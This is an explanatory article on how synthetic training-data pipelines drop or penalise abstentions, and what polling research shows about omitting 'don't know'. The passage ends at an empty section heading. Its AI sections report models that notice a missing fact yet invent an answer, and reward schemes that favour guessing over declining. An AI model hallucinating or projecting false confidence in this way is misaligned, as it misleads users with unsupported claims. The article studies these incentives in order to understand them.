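# What happens when "I don't know" is removed from synthetic training data

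## What abstention is and how a data pipeline loses it

Synthetic training data is material that one AI model writes, labels or grades to train another. The first model is called the teacher and the second the student. Developers use synthetic data because paying people to write millions of answers is slow and expensive, and it now makes up much of the data used to train language models after their initial training on web text. The broader term "synthetic supervision" also includes pass or fail marks from a checking program, as long as no person wrote the mark for that item.

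Many of the pipelines that produce such data have no place for "I don't know". The teacher gets a question and returns an answer, and if it declines, the pipeline often drops the item. A student that has seen only answered questions may go on to answer everything, and so hallucinate, meaning it presents a plausible but false or unsupported statement as fact. Whether the teacher's answers are worse when it has no way to decline is a separate question from whether a student that never sees an abstention can still abstain, and a pipeline may do well on one and badly on the other. Survey researchers have run experiments on the first question for decades, because a questionnaire can also leave out "don't know".

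Definitions of abstention vary. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, defines it as any refusal to answer, whether because of the question, the model's knowledge or human values such as safety. A narrower definition, declining because one lacks the knowledge or evidence to answer well, is more useful for studying honesty, because a model that declines to explain how to build a weapon may know the answer. "Refusal" is then the wider word for declining on any ground. Abstention doesn't require a particular phrase, and *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how models handle unanswerable questions, also counts expressions of high uncertainty and replies that point out a flaw in the question.

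### From prompt to judge

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents the whole pipeline that a team at Amazon used to turn a raw model of 106 billion parameters into an assistant without commissioning new human annotation. The pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates 9.01 million worked examples drawn from 17 public datasets. Other models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the answers in several of those datasets. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In mathematics and coding, a program checks the result. Open-ended writing comes last, with a learned preference score as the reward.

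The imitation step already loses something. In the usual version, as *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) describes it, developers keep the original prompts, swap the original answers for the teacher's, and treat these as hard labels, that is, as simply correct. Training then minimises

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th piece of the teacher's answer and p is the probability that the student gives to that piece. The teacher's confidence appears nowhere in the formula. A lucky guess and a certainty pull on the student equally hard.

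Abstentions themselves can vanish at five points: the instruction, the answer format, the filter, the scoring rule and the judge.

Instructions can strongly affect how often a model abstains, as Li and Gu (2026) show in *AbstentionOPSD*. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, 744 questions, of which 404 had no answer. With no special instruction, the model abstained correctly on 47.0% of the unanswerable questions. Adding two sentences that told it to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if not raised that to 74.8%, while its score on the answerable questions barely changed (90.6% to 90.3%). So a teacher told only to solve the problem will invent answers that it would have withheld under a slightly longer prompt. In Li and Gu's standard example, the price of a 36-minute payphone call falls to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the opening price is missing.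 Models often mention the gap in their written reasoning and then supply a figure anyway. Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7% of the cases where it had spotted the problem. Some instructions remove any reason to abstain by supplying the answer. In one part of the pipeline for *MatVerse* (2026), a materials-science model, the teacher receives the verified final answer and only writes out the steps that lead to it.

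The answer format also loses abstentions, though less visibly. In the Amazon team's reasoning stage, 83.5% of the prompts request a final answer in a box, which a program compares with a short reference answer, typically about five tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The student can write "cannot be determined" in the box, but this matches only if those words are the reference answer.

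Filters probably do the most damage, though there are good reasons for using them. Chang and colleagues drop any reasoning problem for which a strong teacher earns no reward, since many such problems are broken. In a later stage, the teacher attempts each multi-turn conversation four times, and they drop the conversation "as likely unanswerable" if it never passes. But a teacher with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would fail all four about 41% of the time, so this filter must also drop many hard but answerable items. The same stage also removes some conversations in which the right reply is to decline, in order to prevent over-refusal, the habit of turning down harmless requests.

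Older filters relied on wording. *WizardLM* (2023), an early method for having a model write increasingly hard instructions, treated a reply of under 80 words containing "sorry" as a sign that the model was struggling, and discarded the instruction. *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum* (2023) removed replies with phrases such as "As an AI", which made up 1–2% of its samples. Other filters check whether sampled answers agree or whether the question can be answered. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) filters two sets of synthetic maths problems, keeping an item only if a majority of five sampled solutions agree. Agreement between samples is a rough measure of confidence, so the discarded items are disproportionately the ones where the model was unsure. The question filter in *Enoki* (2026), a project on detecting hallucinations, accepts a question only if the accompanying passage fully answers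 it, which removes the questions that call for abstention before any answers are written.

The scoring rule applies once the student is practising. In the reasoning stage of *Rufus-Air*, a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer. The training method samples 16 attempts at each prompt and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If four are right and twelve abstain, the average is 0.25. The abstentions fall below it, so training makes them less likely, just as it would wrong answers. If all sixteen abstain, the pipeline discards the group because identical rewards provide no training signal, so abstaining isn't reinforced in that case either.

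The last part of the pipeline is the judge. For open-ended tasks, the judge is sometimes a person but more often a small neural network that predicts human preferences, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to these training stages. If the people whose preferences it imitates liked full replies better than admissions of ignorance, the network will score replies the same way. Language models can also be trained as judges. In one of the training set-ups in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a model learns to compare pairs of biomedical answers and receives a reward of 1 if its verdict, A or B, matches the reference verdict and 0 otherwise. Declining to choose earns 0, so a model that cannot tell which answer is better does best to guess.

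### Forced, dropped and kept

These losses leave different traces in the finished data. A forced answer is one the teacher gives when the instruction, format or scoring rule leaves it no acceptable way to abstain. It stays in the data and looks like any other answer. A dropped abstention is an item the developers delete because the teacher abstained on it, as in the "sorry" rule of *WizardLM*, so the student is trained on neither a guess nor an admission of ignorance. The Amazon filter is loosely related, since it deletes items the teacher failed, whether or not the teacher abstained.

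A pipeline keeps an abstention when it leaves the question in the training data with the abstention as the target answer. *InSight-doc* (2026), a system that answers questions about long documents, does this deliberately. Its developers started with 5,812 unanswerable questions and kept the 1,614 on which a strong model failed to abstain correctly, because they considered these the useful ones to train on. Some of the labels are doubtful, however. For questions about research posters, the developers counted a question as unanswerable if GPT-5, seeing only the poster, gave a different answer from the original, but GPT-5 may have done so because it misread the poster.

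When abstentions are kept, they are usually a small part of a general training mixture. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, lists 2,268,468 examples for fine-tuning its smaller reasoning model. Of these, 10,227 (0.45%) come from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply comply with. CoCoNot includes unsafe requests as well as unanswerable ones, so its unanswerable requests make up less than 0.45% of the mixture.

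### When declining is the better choice

The theory of when a machine should decline to answer is much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read print, where worn type and electrical noise make some characters ambiguous. Chow treated each reading as a statistical decision and looked for the system with the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then gave an optimal rule for rejecting and a general relation between the error and rejection rates. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates the rule as abstaining whenever the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from abstaining.

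The threshold takes three lines to derive. Let a right answer earn 1 point, let a wrong one lose c points, and let an abstention earn 0. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering is worth on average

p − c(1 − p) = p(1 + c) − c.

That is more than the 0 points for abstaining only if

p > c/(1 + c).

If wrong answers carry no penalty (c = 0), the threshold is 0, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The 1-or-0 reward in the reasoning stage above works this way. With c = 1 the threshold is one half, and with c = 3 it is three quarters, so a system that is 70% sure should abstain. The right value of c depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, but a pipeline that never sets a penalty is using c = 0 by default.

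Chow assumed the probabilities were known. When a system has to estimate them and gets them wrong, separate thresholds for different classes can work better than a single threshold.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, supplied the terms in which researchers now usually discuss selective prediction, that is, prediction by a system that may decline some inputs. Their system is a pair of functions. The classifier f produces an answer, and the selection function g decides whether to give it, with g(x) = 1 for answering and g(x) = 0 for declining. (In general g may also be a probability in between.) In *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, a later paper in the same line, the output for a rejected input is literally "I don't know". Two numbers describe the pair:

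coverage: Φ(f, g) = E[g(X)]

risk: R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ(f, g)

Here E is the average over the inputs X and their true answers Y, and ℓ is the loss, for instance 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk is its error rate on those inputs. Ordinary machine learning is the special case in which g equals 1 everywhere. A dataset made up only of answers fits that case, because it has many examples from which to learn f but none in which g equals 0.

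Lowering risk generally lowers coverage, sometimes to zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied how a classifier can avoid all errors, assuming that the data contain no noise and that the true rule is among the candidates. Their strategy keeps every candidate rule that fits all the training examples and answers only where those rules agree. With a finite set of candidates, the share of rejected inputs shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m as the number of training examples m grows. With infinitely many candidates, there may be no guarantee on coverage. Even for classifiers as simple as a straight line between two classes, they found a distribution of inputs on which any system that must make zero errors has to reject everything.

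### A thousand questions

Suppose a teacher is given 1,000 questions. It is right 95% of the time on 600 of them and 30% of the time on the other 400. Assume that it can tell the two groups apart and abstains on all 400 of the harder questions when the pipeline allows it.

| Treatment of the 400 hard questions | Answers in the data | Wrong answers | Share of answers wrong | Abstentions in the data |
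|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | 1,000 | 310 | 31% | 0 |
| Dropped | 600 | 30 | 5% | 0 |
| Kept | 600 | 30 | 5% | 400 |

Forcing gives full coverage and a risk of 0.31. Dropping and keeping both give a coverage of 0.6 and a risk of 0.05, so the usual measure of data quality, the share of wrong labels, is the same for both. But only the kept set contains examples of declining, 400 of them. Comparing forced with dropped data can therefore help show whether forced answers are worse, but not whether a student needs to see abstentions. That requires comparing dropped with kept data, and even this comparison is imperfect because the kept set also has 400 more questions.

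Abstaining has a downside here too, because the teacher would have got 120 of the hard questions right. Dropping the abstentions loses those answers, and keeping them trains the student to say "I don't know" to questions its teacher could sometimes answer. Whether abstaining is worth it depends on c, the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the teacher scores 690 points by answering everything and 570 by abstaining on the hard questions. At c = 1, the scores are 380 and 540, and at c = 3 they are minus 240 and 480. The two strategies break even at c ≈ 0.43, where the threshold c/(1 + c) reaches 30%.

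### Calibration is a separate matter

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. A calibrated model can still fail to abstain when it should. The teacher in the example could attach "95%" to every easy question and "30%" to every hard one, be perfectly calibrated, and go on answering all 1,000. Abstention requires a separate step that compares the confidence with a threshold and withholds answers that fall below it. Wen and colleagues describe the common methods this way, as a confidence estimate followed by a separate cut-off.

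Calibrated confidence can also be useless for deciding when to abstain. A teacher that assigned 69% confidence to each of the 1,000 questions would be calibrated, since 690 of its answers are right. With c = 1 it would answer everything, and with c = 3 it would answer nothing. Selective prediction needs confidence that differs between the questions a system will get right and the ones it will get wrong. A badly calibrated system that assigns 60% confidence to the easy questions and 50% to the hard ones could abstain well with a cut-off at 55%.

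A model can carry an internal signal that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. Li and Gu fitted simple classifiers to the internal activity of Qwen3-4B and could separate answerable from unanswerable questions with an average score of 0.957, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then trained the model for ten steps on the payphone problem alone. Correct abstention on the unanswerable test questions rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, while the same classifiers' score barely changed, at 0.955, so the training changed how the model used information it already had. It is less certain how far this result extends. A missing price is visible in the text of the question, and Li and Gu expect their method to fall short on subtle factual errors that leave no such internal trace.

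### What "I don't know" can report

"I don't know" is ambiguous. Sometimes the speaker lacks the information, as with the payphone call, where thinking can't supply the missing price. Sometimes the speaker has the information but hasn't worked through it, as with a long calculation or a survey question that a respondent could answer after a minute's thought but would rather skip (survey researchers call such shortcuts satisficing). Sometimes the speaker could answer but is unwilling to.

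Surveys show how hard it is to tell ignorance from unwillingness to answer from the outside. In *Don't Know What You Got*, Hollibaugh, Klingler and Ramey used a 2014 American election study in which people placed politicians on a seven-point ideological scale. More neurotic respondents were markedly more likely to give no answer or "don't know". In the researchers' statistical model, a non-answer can come from either a lack of information or a reluctance to respond. But they also argue that fear of error discourages people from gathering information. If so, unwillingness produces ignorance, and the two can't be cleanly separated.

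If abstention and safety refusal share a mechanism in AI models, a filter that thins out refusals to make an assistant more obliging may also weaken its abstentions. The evidence that they share one is mixed. Li and Gu compared the change that their abstention training makes to Qwen3-4B's weights with the change that safety training would make, and found almost no overlap (a cosine of −0.03, where 1 would mean the same direction). The model's refusals of harmful requests rose from 93.8% to 98.4% on a small test. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) instead reports a shared commitment to decline, with features specific to each type emerging sharply only in the model's final layers. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which also compares ambiguous questions, finds partly shared directions too. The results may be compatible, since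 Li and Gu studied how training changes the weights and the other two papers studied activity inside the running model. But if part of the mechanism is shared, a rule that deletes every short reply containing "sorry" could weaken a student model's abstention more than losing the handful of abstentions it removes would on its own.

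## Opinion polls that leave out "don't know"

Survey researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether opinion questions should offer "don't know". Leaving it out gives the pollster more answers, but some may come from people who have no opinion and make one up. Researchers can't mark the extra answers right or wrong, as they could on a factual quiz, so they have had to look for indirect signs, such as whether people give the same answer when asked again.

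### Non-attitudes and an invented law

The political scientist Philip Converse started the debate over whether poll answers reflect real opinions, using an election study that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews that debate. People's positions on policy questions correlated only weakly from one interview to the next, at about 0.3 to 0.5 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Converse doubted that so many people were changing their minds, because the national totals hardly moved and the changes in each direction would have had to cancel out almost exactly. The answers from 1956 and 1960 were also about as closely related as answers two years apart, whereas real changes of mind would normally add up over time. He concluded that many people had no opinion and picked an answer more or less at random, out of politeness or to hide their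 ignorance. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes.

In a simplified version of Converse's model, each question has two possible answers. Suppose 60% of people have a fixed opinion and 40% toss a coin at every interview. Between the first and second interviews, half of the coin-tossers (20% of the sample) switch answers. The other half repeat their answers by chance and look the same as people with opinions. So 80% of the sample looks consistent, a quarter of them by luck. A third interview can test the model. If the model is right, everyone who switched was guessing, so their second answers should not help predict their third. Converse found almost exactly this pattern on a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business. The fit was looser on the other questions.

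Several researchers reanalysed the same interviews and blamed the changing answers on the questions, since someone whose view hasn't changed can still give different answers to a vague question. Smith thought there was good evidence that many survey answers hide non-attitudes, but doubted that all such answers were random, and saw no sharp line between having no opinion and having a weak one.

The best-known evidence comes from a poll by George Bishop, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, on whether to repeal the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", a law his team had invented. About a third of people took a side. When interviewers first explicitly offered people the option of having no opinion, the share fell to about one in ten. *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick, 1986) reports later experiments with three fictitious issues and attributes much of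 the effect to pressure from the wording of the questions and the way interviewers handled "don't know".

However, these invented opinions aren't all random. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about two real but extremely obscure bills, and 26% to 31% gave an opinion. One was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many people seem to have guessed from the name that it was meant to curb inflation, and supported it for that reason. *Fictitious issues revisited*, a British study that used two invented bills, describes people guessing in the same way. Labour supporters were more likely than others to back an "Agricultural Trade Bill", perhaps because they thought it was about aid to poor countries. People were more likely to give an opinion on the invented bills if they said they were interested in politics, but less likely if they knew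 more about it.

A person who guesses what a bill does from its title will probably make the same guess next year. Their answers may then be stable and fit their party loyalties, although there was never anything to have an opinion about. This is a problem for any test that treats consistent answers as real opinions, including the main test in the most influential argument for leaving out "don't know".

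### The case for leaving it out

Jon Krosnick and twelve colleagues made that case in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), using nine experiments in three household surveys from around 1990. To answer an opinion question well, a person has to work out what it means, recall what they know and feel about the subject, combine this into a judgement and match the judgement to one of the answers on offer. People who are tired or bored may stop early and give any answer that gets them through, which Krosnick and his colleagues call satisficing. "Don't know" suits them because it's always acceptable and takes no thought. If people mostly use the option this way, pollsters who offer it miss real opinions.

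One of the experiments, in a 1989 election study, asked people about their party identification, meaning whether they thought of themselves as Republicans, Democrats or independents. Offering a no-opinion option raised the share of such answers from 1.0% to 12.5%. Because people were randomly assigned to a version of the question, about 11.5% of those who didn't see the option would have taken it. Answers were no more consistent over time in the version with the option. They should have been if those people had no real answer and were therefore guessing, because guessers tend to contradict themselves when asked again.

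Krosnick and colleagues ran a simulation to check whether there were too few guessers to make a visible difference. They took the data from the version with a no-opinion option, replaced each no-opinion answer with a random one and recalculated the consistency, to show what would happen if everyone who wanted the option guessed without it. Consistency was lower in the simulation than among the people who really weren't offered the option, so those who would have chosen it can't all have been answering at random.

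Suppose, for illustration, that people with a real opinion on a two-way question repeat their answer 90% of the time, and guessers repeat theirs 50% of the time. If 11.5% of the sample is guessing, overall consistency falls from 90% to about 85%. If only a third of that group is guessing, it falls to about 88%, a drop that a single survey could easily miss. The simulation's result is therefore strong evidence that not everyone in that group was guessing, but a sizeable minority may have been. The simulation also can't detect people who make up an answer by some fixed habit, as many did with the obscure bills.

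In a different test, Krosnick and colleagues looked at how votes in a mock referendum on a programme to prevent oil spills varied with the price people would have to pay. Support should fall as the price rises, but only among people who take the price into account. If a no-opinion option removes thoughtless votes, the remaining votes should follow the price more closely, but they did not. Voters are less likely to pass this test by habit, since they have to react to a price they have just heard. But someone who had never thought about oil spills could pass it by making up their mind on the spot, so the test measures whether people thought about the question and is only weak evidence of whether they already had an opinion.

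Krosnick and colleagues also looked at who took the no-opinion option. People were more likely to choose it if they had less education, answered in secret instead of aloud, were near the end of the questionnaire or put little effort into the interview. The education result fits either theory, because less educated people may also know less about the issues. The secrecy result does too, since secrecy makes both laziness and ignorance easier to admit. The effect of position is better evidence for satisficing, because people don't know less about politics at the end of an interview than at the start.

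Many survey organisations took the advice and stopped offering "don't know" as an option. When people fill in the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, by themselves, they can skip attitude questions but can't choose "don't know".

### Eight policies, with and without the option

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested the effect of leaving out "don't know" in an online survey. In late 2022 they asked 4,810 American adults whether they supported or opposed eight policies, on subjects including abortion, the minimum wage, vaccine mandates and the estate tax (a tax on the property of people who have died). A random half saw "don't know" below the other answers. The researchers told everyone beforehand that they could skip any question.

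Without a "don't know" option, people left only 10 of 19,240 questions unanswered, or 0.05%. With it, 15% of responses were "don't know" or a skip, ranging from about 6% on the minimum wage to 38.5% on the estate tax. So letting people skip a question isn't equivalent to offering a visible "don't know". After the estate tax question came up a second time without the option, one participant wrote to complain that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

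The balance between support and opposition hardly changed, as the satisficing theory predicts. Across all eight questions, the "don't know" option moved opinion about 1 point away from an even split, which wasn't statistically significant. The largest change on a single question was 3 points, on vaccine mandates.

The results look different when people are grouped by how many of five factual questions about politics they got right. Among those with at most one right answer, offering "don't know" shifted the balance of opinion on the estate tax by 10 points. They divided almost evenly without the option, but with it only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. The same group shifted by 7.2 points on abortion and 5.6 on a recent infrastructure law. People with four or five right answers barely shifted on any of these questions. This would be expected if some poorly informed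 people guess when they can't decline to answer, since guesses pull a group's result towards 50–50. But on capital gains tax, border security and vaccine mandates, the option didn't move the least informed group in the predicted direction.

Random guessing probably doesn't fully explain the estate tax result. About 56% of the least informed people choose "don't know" on that question when it's offered. If all of them guessed at random when it wasn't, support for keeping the tax would rise from 39% to about 45%, but it rose to nearly 50%. The rest of the rise may be chance, because the estimated 10-point increase has a margin of error of about 8 points. Or the guesses may have leaned towards keeping the tax, just as guesses about an unfamiliar bill tend to follow its name.

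Elkjær and Wlezien also estimated how many of the people who would have said "don't know" were answering at random without the option. They assumed that the others had real opinions, with the same balance as the people who did give an opinion when the option was there. Let t be the share supporting a policy among people who answer when they can decline, s the share when they can't, d the share who would decline and r the fraction of those who guess. Then

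s = (1 − dr)t + dr/2,

which gives

r = (t − s) / [d(t − ½)].

Average support without the option was 67.3%. With a 1-point shift and d = 0.15, r comes to about 0.36, close to the published figure of 37%. But the 1-point shift is uncertain, so the same calculation can put r anywhere from 0 (no guessers) to about 0.75. The published estimates of 73% for the least informed and 4% for the best informed are probably no more precise, but they are far enough apart to suggest a real difference.

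The formula also shows why the overall balance is a poor test for guessing. When t is 50%, guesses don't change the result, however many there are. Even at 68% support, random answers from one person in twenty move the total by less than a point.

As a more direct measure, Elkjær and Wlezien asked people after each answer how sure they were. Those who answered despite having a "don't know" option were surer on average than those who didn't have one, by 0.2 standard deviations overall and by 0.6 on the estate tax. This may be because unsure people stopped answering, which would raise the average without making anyone more confident. The difference still counts against pure satisficing, because people who skip a question only to save effort should be about as sure of their opinions as everyone else. But if people save effort mainly on questions where their opinions are weak, both theories predict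 the same result.

### When there is a middle answer

All eight of those questions had two sides, so people without an opinion had to pick one. Many polls use a scale instead, where people without opinions seem to choose answers near the middle.

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran experiments in the United States and Australia to decide how to handle "don't know" in its international surveys. Half of the people rating foreign leaders could say they had never heard of the person. Without that option, 34% of Americans said they had some confidence in Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, and 42% said not too much. With it, those shares fell by 14 and 17 percentage points, while the shares with a lot of confidence or none at all stayed about the same. Both mild answers fell by about 40%, so the ratio between them hardly changed. Australians rating China showed the same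 pattern. When "not sure" was available, the share calling Chinese universities average fell from 47% to 33%, and the share calling Chinese entertainment average fell from 40% to 27%.

The losses were balanced enough that Pew's comparisons between countries mostly stayed the same. The main exception was Americans' confidence in Olaf Scholz, then Germany's chancellor, which differed by 11 points between the two versions. But confidence in Scholz ranged from 16% in Argentina to 76% in the Netherlands, so the United States was towards the low end in both versions. A comparison between countries only a few points apart could easily have changed. Pew says it is inclined to offer the option in future online surveys.

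Van de Maat (2019), in *Public opinion without opinions*, compared four question formats among 5,728 members of a Dutch online panel. When both the question and the answer list mentioned "don't know", people gave no opinion 16% of the time. The rate was 14% when only the answer list included it, and 1% when people could skip the question but saw no "don't know" answer. In the fourth format, they had to answer before they could go on. Among those who gave an opinion, the balance of opinion hardly differed between formats. But on a seven-point scale about income differences, the share choosing the midpoint rose from about 20% with a "don't know" option to nearly 30% without one. Choosing a middle answer in place of "don't know" may also explain why only 15% and 11% of the British sample took a side on the two invented bills. Their answer list included "neither support nor oppose", which a fifth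 to a quarter of them chose.

Van de Maat also timed the answers, reasoning that people who choose "don't know" out of laziness should answer quickly. People took longest when both the question and the answer list mentioned "don't know", averaging 196 seconds for the 14 questions, compared with 181 seconds when they had to give an answer. When only the answer list included "don't know", the time wasn't significantly different from that for forced answers. Van de Maat takes the longer time as evidence that people use "don't know" after careful thought, but the evidence is weak because the slowest format also had more text to read and the difference is only about one second per question.

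### Different questions and different people

Krosnick and colleagues found no sign that people denied a "don't know" option were giving worse answers, while Elkjær and Wlezien estimate that more than a third of such people were guessing. These findings conflict less than they seem to. Most adults can say which party they lean towards, even if some would rather not bother, but many have never thought about the estate tax. "Don't know" is therefore more likely to reflect satisficing when the question is about party, and ignorance when it is about the estate tax. Also, a simulation showing that not everyone who wanted the option was guessing doesn't rule out that a third of them were.

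The two studies also measured different things. Krosnick and colleagues judged the answers of a whole sample together. Elkjær and Wlezien's data also look fine for the whole sample, and the damage appears only after separating people by what they know. The least informed group was just 18% of the sample, so an average can hide the damage.

How people took the surveys may also matter. It's easy to volunteer "I don't know" in a conversation, and in the 1989 study 1.0% of people gave no opinion on party even without the option. In a set of American polls conducted mostly by telephone, the median rate of "don't know" was about 4%, even though most questions didn't offer it. Almost nobody skips questions online. An online poll without the option may therefore force more answers than the interviews of around 1990 did, though none of these studies compared the two kinds of survey using the same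 questions and similar people.

The remaining disagreement is over how many people guess on moderately difficult questions, and the evidence on this is limited. Elkjær and Wlezien's eight questions don't divide clearly into easy and hard. The question on capital gains tax had the second-highest rate of "don't know", at 20%, but didn't show the expected shift among the least informed. The abortion question did show that shift, although nearly everyone said they were sure of their answer.

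### What the pollster gives up

Based on Elkjær and Wlezien's estimates, the table shows roughly how 1,000 answers change when a pollster adds a "don't know" option. The last two columns split the people who choose that option by what they would have done without it.

| Group, averaged over eight questions | Say "don't know" | Would have guessed | Had an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 150 | 56 | 94 |
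| Least informed | 225 | 164 | 61 |
| Best informed | 107 | 4 | 103 |

Among the best-informed respondents, the "don't know" option removes 103 real opinions and only 4 guesses, while among the least informed it removes more guesses than opinions. The uncertainty in the 37% figure affects the whole table, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than any single number.

A pollster who offers "don't know" also needs a larger sample. If 38.5% of people decline to give an opinion on the estate tax, the pollster has to ask about 1,630 people to collect 1,000 opinions. In Pew's experiments, women, young people and people without a degree were the most likely to say they didn't know, so a poll that counts only the remaining opinions underrepresents these groups. The political scientist Adam Berinsky found that some people also use "don't know" to avoid giving a socially unacceptable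 answer on subjects such as racial integration.

A pollster who leaves the option out keeps those opinions, but can no longer tell how many people had none. This can create false majorities. On three of the eight policies Elkjær and Wlezien studied, the leading side had more than half of all respondents only when "don't know" was left out. On the estate tax, a majority supported abolition without the option, but when it was offered, more people chose "don't know" than either side. Leaving it out also distorts comparisons between groups, because guesses pull only the less informed group's results towards the middle. On abortion and the infrastructure law, this reversed which group appeared more supportive. Poorer people score lower on political knowledge on average, so research on whether governments listen more to the rich may be comparing the real preferences of the rich with a mixture of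 preferences and guesses from the poor.

Offering a "don't know" option doesn't protect against false majorities if the pollster then drops those answers and reports percentages of the rest, much as an AI developer might drop a teacher model's abstentions. In Van de Maat's experiment, more than a third of the people who saw the option said they didn't know whether the United Nations had too little power, which made "don't know" the most common response. With those answers left out, the public looked evenly divided.

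Pollsters can also leave out "don't know" and ask how sure people are, which keeps every answer and lets them set the doubtful ones aside later. Elkjær and Wlezien think online surveys need these follow-up questions because so few people skip a question. But their results suggest this would miss some guesses. On the estate tax, 79% of those who answered said they were fairly or extremely sure, so fewer people admitted to being unsure than would have said "don't know" if it had been offered.

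## Knowledge quizzes, paid annotators and what "don't know" hides

Quizzes on political facts have right answers, so researchers can test what "don't know" hides more directly than they can with opinions. They persuade people who would otherwise answer "don't know" to guess, and count how many of the guesses are right. If the guesses are right no more often than chance, "don't know" meant ignorance. If they are right more often, some people knew more than they reported, and treating every "don't know" as ignorance loses correct answers.

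### Bold and cautious guessers

The political scientist Jeffery Mondak has argued that people do hide knowledge by answering "don't know". Researchers usually scored a quiz by counting right answers, which treats "don't know" as a wrong answer. Mondak (1999), in *Reconsidering the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, found that the two behave differently in statistical models, and suspected that personality was distorting the scores.

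Suppose two people each know the answers to four out of ten questions, and every question has three options. One guesses on the other six, gets about two right and scores about six. The other answers "don't know" to those six and scores four. Their scores differ because the quiz measures willingness to guess as well as knowledge. Mondak advised using multiple-choice questions without a "don't know" option, as designers of educational tests do, so that everyone guesses and has the same chance of being right by luck.

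*Developing valid knowledge scales* (2001) compared ways of handling "don't know" in a 1998 pilot for the American National Election Studies and a survey around Tallahassee, Florida. Interviewers asked some people questions that began "Do you happen to know" and accepted "don't know" as an answer. They asked others for their best guess and, in the 1998 pilot, pressed anyone who still said "don't know". In *Political Knowledge*, a review of such experiments, Boudreau and Lupia (2011) report that the answers people gave when pressed were right significantly more often than blind guesses would have been. Women said "don't know" more often than men, and discouraging it cut men's lead in correct answers by about half.

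Winkler (2024), in *Using surveys to assess students' political knowledge*, found a similar pattern in telephone interviews with 950 American high school seniors. Winkler modeled first whether a student answered each question, then whether the answer was right. Students differed far more in willingness to answer than in knowledge, and separating the two shrank the knowledge gap between young men and women by 44%. But nobody asked the students who said "don't know" to guess, so there is no direct evidence that they would have been right.

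Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008), in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, asked 1,006 people in a British telephone survey to judge three statements true or false. Asking for a best guess instead of inviting "don't know" cut "don't know" answers from 33% to 9%. Interviewers later asked people who had accepted the invitation to guess after all. On two of the statements, these guesses were no better than chance. On the third, two-thirds were right, as would happen if a third of these people knew the answer and the rest guessed at random. Sturgis and colleagues concluded that "don't know" conceals little knowledge and advised caution about Mondak's recommendation. Boudreau and Lupia think that three true-or-false questions are too few to settle the matter, and the odd result on the third statement supports their view.

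In 2011, Robert Luskin and John Bullock reached the same conclusion as Sturgis and colleagues, from experiments on two national American samples. *Don't Know Means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011), a blog post about their article, quotes their finding that discouraging "don't know" makes the public look better informed, but "only slightly so" when people answer in their own words and "spuriously so" when they choose from a list. The multiple-choice gain comes from lucky guesses.

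### Correcting for guessing

Researchers can estimate the number of lucky guesses from the number of wrong answers. If a question has k options and people who don't know the answer pick blindly, one guess in k will be right and the rest will be wrong. For every k − 1 wrong answers there should therefore be one lucky right answer. Someone with R right answers and W wrong ones probably knew about

R − W/(k − 1)

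of the answers. The bold guesser in the example has six right and four wrong, which gives 6 − 4/2 = 4. The cautious person has four right and none wrong, which also gives 4. So the correction can treat both people fairly without removing "don't know", as long as the cautious person really knows nothing about the other six questions.

Mondak's objection matters when people have partial knowledge. Suppose both people can rule out one option on each of those six questions. The bold one now gets about three right, for a corrected score of 7 − 3/2 = 5.5, while the cautious one still scores 4 despite knowing as much.

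The correction can make a large difference. *A Measurement Gap?* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2025) reports that when Luskin and Bullock discouraged "don't know", 60.7% of answers were correct, but the correction lowered this to 47.1%. On this estimate, 22% of the correct answers were lucky guesses. The corrected figure may be too low, however, because some people firmly believe their wrong answers. The correction treats those answers as failed guesses and so overestimates the number of lucky ones.

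The same reasoning gives a test for hidden knowledge. Let h be the share of abandoned "don't knows" that hid a known answer, and assume that the others turn into blind guesses. Then

(rise in correct answers) / (fall in "don't know") = h + (1 − h)/k.

Miller and Orr, who argue for removing the option, gave 965 undergraduates eight questions with three options each. Among students encouraged to say "don't know", 61% of answers were right and 21% wrong. Among those without the option, 70% were right and 29% wrong. "Don't know" fell by about 17 points and correct answers rose by 9, while blind guessing would have added fewer than 6. That makes h about 0.3, so some students were hiding knowledge, but most of the abandoned "don't knows" look like ignorance.

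### Workers who have learned to avoid mistakes

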